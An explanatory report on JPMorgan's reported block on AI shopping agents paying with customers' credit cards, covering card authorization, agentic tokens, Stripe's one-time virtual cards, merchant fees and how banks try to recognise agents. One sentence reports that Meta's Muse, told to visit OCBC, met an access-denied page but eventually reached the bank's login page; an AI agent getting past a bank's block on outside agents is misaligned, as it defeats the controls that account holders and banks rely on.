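# JPMorgan's block on AI agents using customers' credit cards

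## What JPMorgan blocked, and how a card payment works

In November 2026 The Wall Street Journal reported that JPMorgan Chase, the largest credit-card issuer in the United States by purchase volume, was blocking AI agents from shopping with its customers' cards. An issuer is the bank that gives a customer a card, lends the money for each purchase and approves or declines each charge. An AI agent is software built on an AI model that carries out tasks for a user, such as choosing and paying for goods, without the user taking each step. Technology companies had released several such agents to the public in the preceding months. Agents could already buy things with cards from Bank of America, Capital One and Citigroup if the customer allowed it.

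The report, by AnnaMaria Andriotis, Ben Glickman and Gina Heeb, appeared on Friday 13 November, according to the payments news site PYMNTS, and Mint republished the full text. The reporters write that JPMorgan "has been blocking agents when consumers give the bots their card information" and that the bank has been slow to allow alternatives its rivals are trying. Most of these alternatives keep the raw card number (the card's own number, expiry date and security code) from the agent, for instance by giving it an agentic token, a substitute number from the card network.

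Both statements come from unnamed "people familiar with the matter". The article doesn't report when the blocking began, how many purchases JPMorgan has stopped or how it recognizes an agent, and it includes no comment from the bank. Executives at other large banks told the Journal that detecting and blocking agents is difficult or even impossible, so some purchases by agents with JPMorgan card numbers may well be getting through.

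At the time of the report, the block still left one way for an agent to charge purchases to a card from Chase, JPMorgan's consumer brand. The payments company Stripe let the agent pay with a one-time virtual card, a new number for a single purchase, and then charged the same amount to the customer's real card. As the Journal describes it, JPMorgan objected to giving the agent the card details themselves and to the token system that Stripe preferred.

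### The agents

Meta's Muse is the best known of the agents involved. Meta introduced it in early September 2026 as a personal agent that can browse, fill out forms, negotiate and make purchases. Cybernews' *JPMorgan blocks outside AI agents from customer accounts* reports that purchases come with free coverage of up to $1,000 per claim for damage, loss and similar problems. Ten days after launch, Muse passed ChatGPT to reach first place in Apple's App Store, according to PYMNTS's *Meta’s Muse Tops ChatGPT as AI Agents Head for Checkout* (2026). La Opinión's *Los bancos empiezan a cerrarles la puerta a los agentes*, citing the technology site 9to5Mac, reports that it has since had more than 10 million downloads. Meta says Muse always asks the user for approval before it buys anything.

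Instinct is a concierge that users instruct by text message. Its developer, Spear Street Technology, launched it by invitation only earlier in 2026 and reached a $10 billion valuation in September (The Paypers, 2026). OpenAI followed with its own agent, Dots, a few weeks after Muse topped the download charts.

Downloads are a poor guide to card use. Payments executives told the Journal that agents were still making only a small number of consumer card purchases, though they expected the number to grow significantly. Spending on JPMorgan's cards came to $539 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to PYMNTS's *JPMorgan Card Spending Hits $539 Billion as Credit Improves* (2026), or nearly $6 billion a day. A million agent purchases at $100 each would be less than 2% of one day's spending. JPMorgan therefore gains or loses little from the block today, and the arguments about it mostly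 concern what agents may be buying in a few years.

Several things besides JPMorgan's policy keep the number low. Only 35% of consumers would let an agent access their saved payment credentials, according to survey data in PYMNTS's *Jamie Dimon Slams the Door on Rogue AI Agents*. Some merchants also block agents before a charge reaches any bank. Amazon blocked Muse from its marketplace in September, saying the agent appeared to capture and store customers' credentials, and United Airlines announced in November that it would keep personal AI assistants from booking tickets on its systems. Walmart, by contrast, said it would let customers authorize agents and would record which purchases the agents initiated.

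### A $100 purchase, step by step

Suppose a customer with a JPMorgan credit card buys a pair of shoes for $100 from an online shop. At the checkout, the customer types in the card number, expiry date and security code, usually with a billing address. The shop sends these details to its acquirer, the bank or processor that handles its card payments, rather than directly to JPMorgan. The acquirer turns them into a standard electronic request containing the card number, the amount, the identity and type of the merchant, and a marker that the purchase took place online. It sends this request to the card network, a company such as Visa or Mastercard that carries messages between banks and sets the rules and fee schedules. The network uses the first digits of the card number, which identify the card's issuer, to route the request to JPMorgan.

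JPMorgan's computers then have about a second to approve or decline the purchase. They check that the card is active, that nobody has reported it stolen and that $100 fits within the customer's remaining credit. They can also compare the security code and address with the bank's records. They score the purchase for fraud, using the customer's past spending and known patterns of theft. The answer goes back to the shop along the same path. The card industry calls a yes an "authorization", but "issuer approval" is a clearer name. It sets aside $100 of the customer's credit, but no money has moved yet.

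Settlement, the actual movement of money, usually follows within a few days. Once the shoes ship, the acquirer submits the charge to the network, which works out what each bank owes. JPMorgan pays the $100 minus an interchange fee, the part of the merchant's card cost that goes to the issuer. The network and the acquirer charge smaller fees of their own. For example, a hypothetical interchange fee of $1.80, network fee of 15 cents and acquirer's fee of 35 cents would leave the shop with $97.70. Interchange fees are generally higher for premium rewards cards than for basic cards, and tend to be higher for commercial cards than for consumer ones. The customer still owes JPMorgan the full $100, and repays it with the monthly bill or over a longer period with interest.

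A card payment can also be reversed. If the customer changes their mind, the shop may take the shoes back and send a refund. If the shoes never arrive, or the customer does not recognize the charge, the customer can dispute it with JPMorgan. The bank can then reverse the payment under the network's rules, whether or not the shop agrees, in a process called a chargeback. JPMorgan recovers the $100 from the acquirer, and the acquirer recovers it from the shop. The shop may contest the claim with evidence, such as a delivery record. If it fails, it has usually lost both the shoes and the money, and it often owes its acquirer a fee.

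An agent with the raw card number changes only the start of this sequence, by filling in the checkout page in the customer's place. The shop, the acquirer and the network then process the details as usual. JPMorgan can stop the sale only at the point where it decides whether to approve the charge. The Journal does not describe how the block works, but JPMorgan probably declines the charge at this step.

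"Authorization" can mean the customer's permission or the bank's approval, and a charge can have one without the other. A thief with a stolen card number may get the bank's approval for a purchase the customer knows nothing about. Under JPMorgan's block, the customer has told the agent to buy something, but the bank declines the charge. The difference matters legally because the customer's permission helps determine who bears the loss when a purchase goes wrong, and the bank's approval doesn't prove that the customer gave permission.

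### The October block on account access

A month before the Journal's report, JPMorgan had announced a different restriction, on outside AI agents logging in to customers' bank accounts. During the bank's third-quarter earnings call on 13 October 2026, the Bank of America analyst Ebrahim Poonawala asked JPMorgan's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, about the risk that agents pose to banks. "You don't want rogue agents, and there could be thousands of them," Dimon answered, as quoted in ABC Money's *Dimon says JPMorgan will not let outside AI agents into customer accounts* (2026). He also said that JPMorgan uses agents internally and is "not against agents or for agents". A spokesperson told Hong (2026), in *‘You don’t want rogue agents'*, that when the bank detects an outside agent trying to get into an account with a customer's banking credentials, it blocks the attempt. Agents can still read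 some information, such as balances, through data-sharing companies like Plaid, but they cannot send money or pay bills, and The Paypers found no timeline for letting them do so. JPMorgan also revised its Digital Services Agreement, the contract for its website and app, so that the bank can treat what an agent does inside an account as the customer's own instruction. The new terms apply from 27 October according to Durva More's *JPMorgan, Citi, Bank of America warn customers they could be liable*, but from 1 January 2027 according to National Law Review's *Major Banks Move to Block or Limit Customer-Directed AI Agents* (2026). Within a week of Dimon's remarks, Charles Schwab, Citigroup and Wells Fargo also announced restrictions or new terms.

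A login gives an agent far more power than a card number does, though news coverage often treats the account block and the card block as one policy. The March 2026 version of JPMorgan Chase's *Digital Services Agreement* (2026) covers bill payment, wire transfers, transfers between accounts and payments to other people through Zelle, a payment service that US banks share. Software that logs in with the customer's password may be able to use all of these services. National Law Review points out that the bank's systems cannot tell such an agent from the customer, and the agent has the customer's full permissions, with no limits of its own and no separate audit trail.

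A credit card number opens none of those services. It can only create charges. Each charge has to go to a merchant that accepts cards, fit within the credit limit and win issuer approval, and the customer can dispute it afterwards. The money that leaves first is the bank's loan, so the customer has some time to notice a mistake before paying for it. An agent that holds only a credit card number also cannot move the customer's savings to a bank that pays more interest, which is one of the things that banks fear from agents with logins. (Debit cards are a partial exception, because a debit charge comes straight out of a deposit account.)

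Dimon himself has blurred the distinction. In a speech to the Economic Club of Chicago, also covered by ABC Money, he said that if agents can make payments for customers, "that means you have to give them your bank code". That is a fair description of an agent that pays bills from a checking account, but it is wrong for an ordinary card purchase because the agent doesn't need a bank password.

JPMorgan's published conditions mainly concern access to its own systems. JPMorgan Chase's *Terms of use* for its website require any AI agent that interacts with those systems to identify itself as one, and the bank reserves the right to limit or cut off its access. These terms don't fit card purchases well, because an agent that buys shoes never visits the bank's website, and the charge reaches JPMorgan through the acquirer and the network. The Digital Services Agreement, at least in its March version,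 leaves existing cardmember agreements in force and generally gives them priority where the two conflict. The October announcements are thus weak evidence about the card block. They make it more believable, since they show that the bank was already wary of outside agents, but the danger Dimon described was software acting inside an account. His reasoning may not apply to a card with a credit limit and a dispute process, and JPMorgan did not argue in October that it does.

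### From the report to early December

Later coverage adds little about cards. In late November, The Straits Times' *OCBC blocks AI agents like Muse from transacting on users’ behalf* repeated that JPMorgan had blocked agents from accounts and from buying with customers' credit cards, without quoting the bank on either point. EURweb's *Major Banks Warn About AI Access to Customer Accounts*, a round-up of bank policies, describes JPMorgan's ban on sharing login credentials but mentions no change on cards. Neither article includes a confirmation or denial from JPMorgan. The card block is best treated as credibly reported by more than one source in or close to the industry, but its start date and exact scope remain unknown.

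JPMorgan has meanwhile kept testing agents whose limits it can set. On 18 November it presented a trial with Hyundai Card, the financial arm of the Korean carmaker, in which agents managed a simulated company's cash without real money. When a German subsidiary's account fell below €4.5 million, Hyundai Card's agent collected quotes from three banks and bought euros with pounds from a British subsidiary. JPMorgan's software first checked the agent's identity and its authority to place each order, and either rejected orders over the limit or passed them to a human finance manager, according to iProUP's *JPMorgan prueba agentes de IA que hacen pagos y cambian divisas* (2026). The trial covered corporate treasuries, so it doesn't help cardholders who want Muse to shop for them. It does suggest that JPMorgan objects mainly to payments by software whose identity and instructions it cannot check.

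A change at Mastercard matters more to cardholders. iProUP's *Mastercard presentó su plan para los pagos con agentes de IA* (2026) reported on 3 December that Jorn Lambert, Mastercard's chief product officer, told a forum in Miami that the network had switched entirely from virtual card numbers to agentic tokens for agents' purchases the week before. If the change extends to Stripe's one-time cards, agents might no longer be able to use those cards to buy things for Chase customers, at least on Mastercard's network. Those customers would then need JPMorgan to accept agentic tokens, which it had been slow to adopt.

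## Three ways an AI agent can pay with a card

An AI agent needs some kind of card number to pay at an online checkout. It can use the customer's raw card number, an agentic token or a one-time virtual card. Suppose a customer asks an agent to buy running shoes for $200, including shipping, with a Chase credit card. The shoes and the bill are the same whichever number the agent uses, but the risks and JPMorgan's response differ.

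| | Raw card number | Agentic token | One-time virtual card |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the agent holds | The real card details | A substitute number for this agent only | A new card number for one purchase |
| What the shop sees | An ordinary card payment | A card payment, sometimes with proof of the agent's identity | A payment with a commercial card from another bank |
| What JPMorgan sees | A $200 charge from the shop | A $200 charge from the shop, with data about the agent | A $200 charge from Stripe |
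| Spending limit | The customer's remaining credit | The amount the customer sets | The $200 the customer approves |
| JPMorgan's response | Blocks it | Has been slow to allow it | Lets it through |

### Raw card number

The customer types the card details into a chat with the agent or saves them in its settings. The agent finds the item, fills in the checkout page and submits the order. The payment then takes the usual route to JPMorgan.

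The request that reaches the bank doesn't include what the customer asked the agent to buy. It also doesn't identify the buyer as software, so JPMorgan has to infer that from indirect signs. The shop receives ordinary card details too, though it may notice that the visitor doesn't browse its pages the way a person would.

The payment system doesn't limit the agent to $200. If it orders five pairs by mistake, the $1,000 charge can go through as long as the customer has enough credit left. Developers can build limits into the agent, such as Muse's request for approval before each purchase, but neither the shop nor JPMorgan can check whether an agent with a raw card number has followed them.

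Even after the shoes arrive, anyone who has the number can try it at other online shops until the card expires or the bank replaces it. The customer can ask the agent to delete the number but can't confirm that every copy is gone. Stripe's developer guide *Enable agents to spend* warns that an agent that prints card details in its output can leave them in the model's context, transcripts and log files. That warning concerns one-time cards, whose numbers soon stop working, whereas a raw card number left in the same places could work for years.

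### How ordinary tokens work

Agentic tokens build on the technology behind Apple Pay. When a customer adds a card to Apple Pay, the card network creates a token, a substitute number for use on that phone. The issuer has to agree and may first check the customer's identity, for instance by texting a code. To pay, the customer unlocks the phone, which sends the token and a code it generates for that payment alone. The network looks up the real card number and forwards the request to the issuer.

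The shop therefore never receives the real number. A thief who steals the token from the shop's records can't do much with it, because only the customer's phone can generate the codes. If the customer loses the phone, the issuer can cancel the token without replacing the card.

Online shops use similar tokens for cards that customers save in their accounts, and each token normally works only at the shop that saved the card. American Banker's *Stripe advances security for agentic commerce* compares the new agentic tokens to these saved-card tokens.

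JPMorgan already allows Chase cards in digital wallets, but its terms let it decide which cards customers can add, block a card in a wallet from certain purchases and stop working with a wallet provider at any time (Chase, 2025). The bank's reluctance about agentic tokens is therefore unlikely to come from an objection to substitute card numbers in general.

### What an agentic token adds

With Apple Pay, the customer approves the payment on the phone at the moment of purchase. But an agent may buy shoes hours after the customer asked for them, from a shop the customer has never visited. Visa built Visa Intelligent Commerce for such purchases, and Mastercard built Mastercard Agent Pay. According to the Journal's article in Mint, their tokens come with data on what the customer wants to buy, how much the agent may spend and whether the agent is trusted.

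Visa's documentation for developers describes the setup in detail. The agent's developer first has to register with Visa and pass its checks before the agent can handle real cards. Visa also keeps a registry that lets it verify agents' digital signatures. The customer then adds the card to the agent, which takes four steps:

1. The customer enters the card details in the agent's app, which encrypts them and sends them to Visa.
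2. Visa creates a token for that agent. The app keeps a reference to the token and doesn't store the card number for later purchases.
3. JPMorgan can require the customer to prove their identity, for example with a code sent by text message, in the bank's own app or in a phone call.
4. The customer creates a passkey, a cryptographic key on their phone or computer that a fingerprint, face scan or PIN unlocks.

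If the customer can't create a passkey, the agent can't buy anything for them unless Visa has approved an exception. *Agentic Credentials for Purchases*, a guide from Basis Theory, which helps developers connect to Visa's system, compares adding a card this way to adding one to Apple Pay.

For the shoes, the customer might tell the agent to spend up to $200 by Friday. The agent turns this into an instruction for Visa. In Visa's technical specification, an instruction includes a description of the purchase, a maximum amount and an expiry time. The customer confirms the instruction with the passkey.

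Visa's overview of the product describes the rest of the purchase. The agent asks Visa for payment details for this shop and this amount, and Visa checks the request against the customer's instruction. The agent then enters the details in the shop's checkout form, or sends them through a direct connection if the shop has one. When the shop's acquirer requests the $200, Visa compares that request with the agent's earlier one. Visa then replaces the token with the real card number and sends the request to JPMorgan, which approves or declines the charge as usual.

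These comparisons catch different errors. If the agent tried to buy a $240 pair, Visa should refuse to give it payment details. If the agent asked for $200 but the shop tried to charge $240, Visa should stop the charge. Confirming that the money goes to the right shop is harder, because the agent may identify the shop by its website while the acquirer uses a different name or number. Visa says the system needs a way to link the two, and describes the product as still in development. Limits on the price and the shop also can't prevent the agent from ordering the wrong size.

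The customer can change or cancel the instruction before the agent has used it. Cancelling the token itself ends the agent's access without affecting the plastic card or the customer's other tokens. If the agent has the raw card number, the only reliable way to end its access is to replace the card.

Mastercard Agent Pay is based on the same idea. Digital Transactions (2026) describes both networks' tokens as digital credentials that let authorized agents start payments for a customer. PYMNTS's *Mastercard Backs Tokenized Card Payments for Agentic Commerce* (2026) adds that Mastercard wants agents to pay with a token for the customer's chosen card, so the card's rewards and controls still apply.

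### Why the issuer has to cooperate

An issuer can block an agentic token at several points. Visa accepts only cards in a particular token program. The issuer may then reject the customer's identity check or be unable to carry one out. Even after setup succeeds, it can decline every charge the agent makes. PYMNTS's *Visa and Mastercard Put Tokens in Charge of AI Commerce* (2026) notes that the merchant, the issuer and the network must all recognize an agent before it can complete a purchase.

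A network's announcement that its cards are ready therefore doesn't guarantee that an agent can pay with them. In 2025 Mastercard said that all its US cardholders would be able to use Agent Pay by that year's holiday season, starting with customers of Citi and U.S. Bank. A year later, the Journal reported that JPMorgan was still slow to adopt agentic tokens. The two statements may be consistent, because the Journal didn't specify which network's tokens JPMorgan had held back, and a network can prepare a card for tokens before the issuer is willing to approve the charges.

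The Journal's sources said JPMorgan was at odds with the token technology Stripe uses. Stripe runs Link, a digital wallet that saves customers' cards for use at many shops and has more than 300 million users. Customers can connect an agent to Link instead of giving it their card number. Stripe says Muse can pay with a US customer's saved payment method at more than a million businesses that accept Link, without ever receiving the card details.

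Purchases through Stripe can involve two tokens. Payments Dive explains that the agent gives the shop a token created by Stripe, and Stripe obtains an agentic token from the card network. With Stripe's token, the shop doesn't have to deal with each network's system. It also puts Stripe between the customer's agent and the issuer.

Neither the Journal nor JPMorgan has given a technical reason for the bank's objection. The bank may object to the networks' tokens, to the way Stripe handles them or to the agents that Stripe serves. An objection to all agentic tokens seems less likely, since the bank's merchant-services arm, J.P. Morgan Payments, is helping to test them, according to Visa (2026). But JPMorgan lends the money when a customer uses one of its credit cards, so it may want stronger evidence of the customer's wishes then than when it accepts a payment for a shop.

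### One-time virtual card

A one-time virtual card works without JPMorgan's support for agentic tokens, because the shop receives a card that Stripe provides through Link, not a JPMorgan card. Stripe built Link's wallet for agents on its existing card-issuing business, as Hill explains in the launch post, *Giving agents the ability to pay*.

The agent first finds the shoes and checks how the shop takes payment. If the shop has an ordinary card form, the agent sends Link a spend request. According to Stripe, the request must include the shop's name and web address, the amount, and a description of at least 100 characters for the customer to read. One of Stripe's example requests is for a pair of running shoes at $120 plus $11 shipping, with a note that the customer chose them after comparing three options with the agent.

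The customer has 30 minutes to approve the request on Link's website or in its app. Muse users can also approve the total in their chat with the agent. Link then gives the agent a new card number with its own security code, expiry date and billing address. In one of Stripe's examples, the card stops working 12 hours after the agent made the request.

The agent enters this number at the checkout as it would any other card number. The shop's acquirer sends the request for $200 to the bank that issued Stripe's virtual card, rather than to JPMorgan. Just after that payment goes through, Stripe charges $200 to the customer's Chase card to pay off the virtual card.

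The agent can't use the card twice or spend more than the customer approved. If the shop adds an unexpected delivery charge, the agent has to ask the customer to approve the new total. Stripe can also limit the card to one merchant and one currency, and its wallet can cap spending per purchase, per day and per 30 days. A thief who copied the number would therefore have little time to use it and could spend at most $200.

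Reviewing each purchase also protects the customer, but Hill writes that Stripe plans to let people set spending limits and choose when an agent can buy without asking again. Without that review, the virtual card would still cap the loss from each purchase, but the customer might not notice a bad choice until the order arrived.

JPMorgan can still delay or decline a payment on the Chase card. Under Stripe's instructions, if the issuer requires a 3-D Secure check, the purchase waits until the customer confirms the online payment with the bank, perhaps in its app. If the issuer declines the card, the customer has to choose another.

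The Journal doesn't explain why JPMorgan lets these charges through. The bank may be unable to identify them, or it may accept them because Stripe has already asked the customer to approve the purchase and capped the amount.

The bank seems to have the contractual right to stop agents from paying through Link. Chase's wallet terms cover any online service that stores customers' cards for electronic payments, and Link fits that description. Rejecting every Link payment would also affect people who use it to shop for themselves. But the shop usually appears as the merchant in an ordinary Link purchase, so JPMorgan may be able to recognize the agents' charges, which come from Stripe instead. If it can, it is choosing not to block them.

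### What JPMorgan stops seeing

JPMorgan learns which shop is charging its customer if the agent pays with a raw card number or an agentic token. If the agent pays with a virtual card, that information goes to the bank that issues Stripe's card, and JPMorgan receives a separate charge from Stripe. Stripe could include the shop's name as a label on that charge, but neither the Journal nor Stripe's instructions for developers describe how the charge appears to the issuer of the customer's own card.

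A missing shop name would make fraud harder for JPMorgan to detect. Suppose a fake shoe shop takes $200 from each of 50 Chase customers and delivers nothing. If their agents had used raw card numbers, JPMorgan could notice the complaints about one merchant and start declining its charges. If they had used virtual cards, JPMorgan would see 50 charges from Stripe, which also handles many honest purchases. Stripe would be better placed to spot the pattern.

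Issuers also use the type of merchant to judge whether a purchase fits the customer's habits and, on some cards, to calculate rewards. A customer whose card gives extra rewards at certain shops could lose them if the issuer records the purchase under Stripe's business category instead of the shop's.

Disputing a purchase also becomes less direct, because the customer's Chase statement shows a payment to Stripe and the shop's records show a different card. Stripe may take on some of the responsibility, since its *Consumer Terms of Service* refers to additional duties toward customers who buy goods with Link's agent wallet.

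As long as JPMorgan blocks raw card numbers and is slow to support agentic tokens, a Chase customer's agent has a reason to use Stripe's virtual card, the method that gives the bank the least information. An agentic token would give the bank the shop's name, along with data on the agent and the customer's limit.

### What the shop pays

Merchants have complained to Visa and Mastercard that they pay higher fees on average for virtual cards than they would for customers' own cards, according to Mint. The fees are higher because the networks treat the virtual card as a commercial card, even when the buyer is a consumer.

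An interchange fee is usually a percentage of the price plus a fixed amount. For an online purchase with a basic consumer credit card, Mastercard (2026) sets the fee at 1.95% plus 10 cents, or $4.00 on a $200 purchase. For a commercial prepaid card, the fee is 2.65% plus 10 cents, or $5.40. By this estimate, the virtual card adds $1.40 to the interchange fee.

The extra cost depends on the card it replaces. The table uses a standard $200 online purchase, with Mastercard's rates from April 2026 and the rates Visa (2025) introduced in October 2025. Visa has since changed some of its rates.

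| Type of card | Mastercard fee | Visa fee |
|---|---|---|
| Basic consumer credit card | $4.00 | $3.88 |
| Mid-range consumer credit card (World or Visa Signature) | $4.50 | $4.20 |
| Consumer credit card with the highest rate | $5.30 | $5.30 |
| Commercial prepaid card | $5.40 | $5.40 |
| Corporate credit card | $5.50 | $5.50 |
| Small-business credit card | $5.40 to $6.10 | $5.40 to $6.10 |

If Stripe's card is a commercial prepaid card, the shop pays about $1.40 to $1.50 more than for a basic consumer card, but only 10 cents more than for a top-rate one. Stripe's *Issuing Bank Terms* show that the company runs a commercial prepaid program in the United States, but not whether Link's virtual cards belong to it. If Link's cards count as small-business credit cards instead, the extra cost could reach $2.22.

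These sums are small compared with the price of the shoes, but they can matter to the shop. If it makes a 5% profit, or $10 on the pair, an extra $1.40 takes 14% of that profit. When the customer pays with a premium card, the added cost to the shop is close to zero. So the merchants' complaint is correct on average, but weakest for the rewards cards that already cost them the most.

Some shops would pay a different amount. A shop on a flat-rate plan pays its acquirer the same rate for every card, so the acquirer bears the difference, at least until the acquirer raises its prices. Some large merchants pay less than the published rates, as Hayashi, Routh and colleagues (2026) note in a summary of US card fees. If their discounts apply only to consumer cards, the extra cost of the virtual card is even larger for them. A federal cap keeps fees far lower on prepaid cards from large banks. Under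 Mastercard's schedule, the fee on a capped card would be about 31 cents, so the merchants' complaint suggests the bank behind Stripe's card is exempt.

The higher fee may make the virtual card affordable for Stripe. Each pair of shoes now involves two card payments, one from the virtual card to the shop and one from the customer's Chase card to Stripe. Stripe has to cover JPMorgan's interchange fee on the second payment, which is $5.30 if Stripe pays the published rate for a top-rate consumer card. The shop's $5.40 fee goes to the bank behind the virtual card, which may share it with Stripe. That $5.40 would just cover the $5.30, while a $4.00 fee would leave a gap of $1.30. Stripe hasn't published its actual costs, so this is only a likely explanation.

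JPMorgan still collects an interchange fee on the Chase card. The extra amount the shop pays mainly covers the additional step between the customer's card and the shop, rather than adding to JPMorgan's income.

An agentic token avoids most of this extra cost because the fee still depends on the customer's own card. Visa's October 2025 schedule took 0.10 percentage points off the fee for most online purchases with tokens, or 20 cents on $200. Visa has since reduced that discount and introduced a network fee of 0.05%, or 10 cents on $200, according to CMSPI's *April 2026 U.S. Network Fee Updates* (2026). Tokens may no longer be cheaper for the shop than raw card numbers, but they should generally still be cheaper than commercial virtual cards.

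### Returns and lost customer data

Merchants also told the Journal that temporary cards make returns harder to process. The article doesn't explain why, but the likely problem is that shops normally send refunds to the card that paid. The customer returning the shoes has a Chase card, but the receipt shows the last digits of a virtual card that no longer works for purchases. A shop that looks up orders by card number may not find the sale. Stripe's system records refunds against the original spend request, so a refund can succeed even if staff can't match the cards.

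The problem will grow if agents' purchases are returned more often. Some payments executives told the Journal they were already seeing more returns from agents than from customers who shop for themselves.

Merchants told the Journal of another complaint, which applies however an agent pays. When an agent does the browsing, they see less of how their customers shop. Shops use details such as which shoes people compare and what makes them leave to recommend other products. Visa has proposed that shops be able to identify the customer behind an agent, which would let them personalize the visit and credit the purchase to the customer's existing account.

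## How an issuer can tell an agent from its customer

JPMorgan can block agents' purchases only if it can tell them apart from the purchases its customers make themselves. The first step is identification, which means working out which software is acting, for instance that Muse filled in the checkout page. Authentication means proving that identity, so that a thief's program can't pass itself off as Muse. Permission is what the customer has allowed the software to do, such as spend up to $200 on running shoes. Identification may be enough to block an agent, but a bank that wants to allow some agents also needs authentication.

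A correct card number doesn't show who entered it, because the customer, a relative, a thief and an agent would all enter the same digits. Card networks introduced the security code to show that an online buyer has the card in hand, but a customer who gives an agent the card number usually gives it the code and billing address too.

Software can also identify an agent without authenticating it. Fingerprint's *How to Detect Meta’s Muse AI Agent Traffic* describes a product that websites can install to recognize automated visitors. When the product infers that a visitor is Muse, it reports the name and rates its confidence as high, medium or low. It still lists the visitor's identity as "unknown" because Muse provides no proof of it.

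### What reaches the bank

An ordinary online charge contains mainly the card details, the shop and the amount, so there is little in it that could reveal an agent. If the shop asks for an address check, the bank compares only the numbers in the street address and the postal code.

The shop can see much more than the issuer. Its website can record the visitor's browser type and network address, which shows roughly where the connection comes from. It can also record how quickly the visitor moves between pages and fills in forms. Bot-detection software relies on signals like these, which normally stay with the shop and the security companies it hires.

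In a 3-D Secure check, the shop sends the issuer some of this information, including details of the buyer's browser and device, such as the network address. The issuer uses it to decide whether the customer has to confirm the purchase. But US shops can usually choose whether to request the check, and most online purchases there go ahead without it.

Device data can also be ambiguous. Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) describes Muse as running on its own virtual machine in the cloud, so a bank might notice a device that the customer has never used before. It would notice the same thing when a customer starts using a new laptop.

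Asking the customer to confirm a purchase doesn't show whether an agent made it either, because someone who sent an agent to buy shoes will say yes. This probably makes it harder for banks to build a good detector for agents. Banks learn to recognize fraud partly from the charges that customers report, and customers have no reason to report an agent that bought the right thing.

These gaps help explain why executives at other large banks consider stopping agents "difficult-to-impossible", as Mint reports. Banks can stop agents more easily on their own websites, where they can observe the visitor's browser directly. Charles Schwab's chief executive, Rick Wurster, said that 10 to 20 times a week the firm blocks unauthorized agents that try to move clients' money, according to National Law Review. Detection can still fail on a bank's own website. When The Straits Times told Muse to visit OCBC,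 a Singapore bank that blocks outside agents, Muse first met an "access denied" page but eventually reached the login page.

### How JPMorgan might recognize agents

JPMorgan's method is not public. The other executives' doubts don't contradict the report of a block, since a bank can stop some agents even if it can't stop them all. At least three explanations are possible.

JPMorgan may be using the customer's spending pattern and whatever device data it receives to infer that software is using the card. It also processes card payments for shops, which may give it information that some other issuers lack. This approach could detect agents that the bank has never heard of, but it would also mistake some people for agents.

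The bank could instead act when the customer first saves the card. Many apps test a new card with a charge of zero or a few cents. If an agent's developer runs this test under its own name, JPMorgan can decline it, and the app may then refuse the card. This would rarely affect people shopping for themselves, but the bank would miss any developer that it didn't recognize or that skipped the test.

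Or JPMorgan may have asked developers to reject its cards, which an app can recognize from their first digits. Amazon similarly asked Meta to remove its store from Muse. Neither the Journal nor JPMorgan has reported such an arrangement with a card issuer, and it would depend on each developer cooperating.

### Two kinds of error

A bank that has to guess whether a customer or an agent is using a card will let some agents through and decline some customers whose browsing or spending looks automated. For example, a customer can look automated when a password manager fills in a whole form at once.

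The balance between these mistakes depends heavily on how common agents are. Suppose agents make 1,000 of the 1 million online purchases on a bank's cards, or 0.1%. The bank's detector catches 90% of the agents' purchases and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. These rates are invented, as neither JPMorgan nor the Journal has published real ones.

The detector stops 900 agent purchases and misses 100. It also stops 9,990 (1%) of the other 999,000 purchases. Although the detector sounds accurate, the bank declines about 11 purchases made by people for every agent purchase it stops. The table shows what happens as agents become more common and the detector stays the same.

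| Agents' share of purchases | Agent purchases stopped | Agent purchases missed | People wrongly declined | Share of declines that stop an agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 900 | 100 | 9,990 | 8% |
| 1% | 9,000 | 1,000 | 9,900 | 48% |
| 10% | 90,000 | 10,000 | 9,000 | 91% |

If agents make a share *p* of purchases, and the detector catches a share *c* of them and wrongly flags a share *f* of the rest, then the share of declines that stop an agent is *pc* / (*pc* + (1 − *p*)*f*). When *p* is very small, false alarms outnumber the agents caught unless *f* is even smaller. For the case in the first row of the table, the bank could wrongly flag only about 1 in 11,000 ordinary purchases if it were to catch ten agents for each person declined.

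The bank can make the detector more cautious, but then it misses more agents. A version that wrongly flags only 0.1% of people and catches half the agents would block 500 purchases by agents and 999 by people, so most of its declines would still be mistakes.

Websites face the same choice. In *Des agents silencieux sont déjà présents sur votre site*, a post for the security company Akamai, Maynard warns that looser detection can let in malicious bots, while stricter detection can block actions that customers have approved. A shop that blocks everything automated will lose real sales, but lawyers writing for Mondaq say that a customer's shopping agent and a criminal's card-testing software can look very similar at checkout.

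Even when an issuer correctly identifies an agent, blocking it stops a purchase that the customer probably asked for. Because agents still make few card purchases, a broad block based on guesswork would mostly stop people shopping for themselves. The report therefore more plausibly describes a narrower block, aimed at a few agents that JPMorgan can recognize with confidence, which would leave many agent purchases untouched.

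### Agents that sign their requests

A bank or shop would have to guess less if agents proved their identity. Browsers already send websites a short label describing themselves, but any program can copy it. Web Bot Auth, a proposed internet standard, replaces the label with a digital signature.

The agent's developer creates a pair of cryptographic keys, keeps the private one secret and publishes the other. Each time the agent requests a web page, it attaches a signature that only the private key can produce, and the website checks it with the published key. Lohe and Allen's *Securing agentic commerce* explains how Cloudflare, a company that protects and delivers websites, performs this check for shops. Cloudflare looks up the agent's key, confirms that the signature hasn't expired (in the paper's example, it lasts an hour) and rejects any request that reuses a one-time code, so a criminal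 can't simply copy a signed request and send it again.

Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, launched in October 2025, applies this system to shopping. Visa keeps a registry of approved agents and their public keys, and Mastercard keeps a similar one for Agent Pay. The agent also has to declare whether it is browsing or paying, so a shop could let it compare shoes but refuse its order. Visa's *Getting started with Trusted Agent Protocol* says that further signatures can help the shop recognize the customer and handle the payment.

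All of this helps the shop more than the bank. The agent signs its requests to the shop's website, but an ordinary card charge doesn't carry that signature on to JPMorgan. The bank needs the card network to pass the information along, which is one purpose of agentic tokens. Visa (2026) announced in June that it was adding data to its tokens about the transaction type, where the token is being used and who is paying. It is also adding a trust signal based on how the token was set up and how it has been used since.

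Signatures also can't reveal an agent that doesn't sign. An unsigned visitor may be a person, a customer's agent or a criminal's bot. According to Search Engine Journal's *Cloudflare Gives AI Agents Wallets That Pay For What They Access* (2026), Cloudflare lets agents' developers decide whether to declare an identity, but also lets businesses require one.

### Who identifies their agents

The system was in use by late 2026 but was far from universal. In September the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops technical standards for the internet, adopted a draft by Meunier of Cloudflare and Major of Google as a working document, according to specification.website's *Web Bot Auth*. It is not yet a finished standard. Lumar's *Web Bot Auth directory* lists OpenAI among the companies that sign agents' requests, and Cloudflare, Vercel and Akamai among those that check them, but calls the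 practice niche on the open web. CHEQ reports that Google began signing requests from its bots in June.

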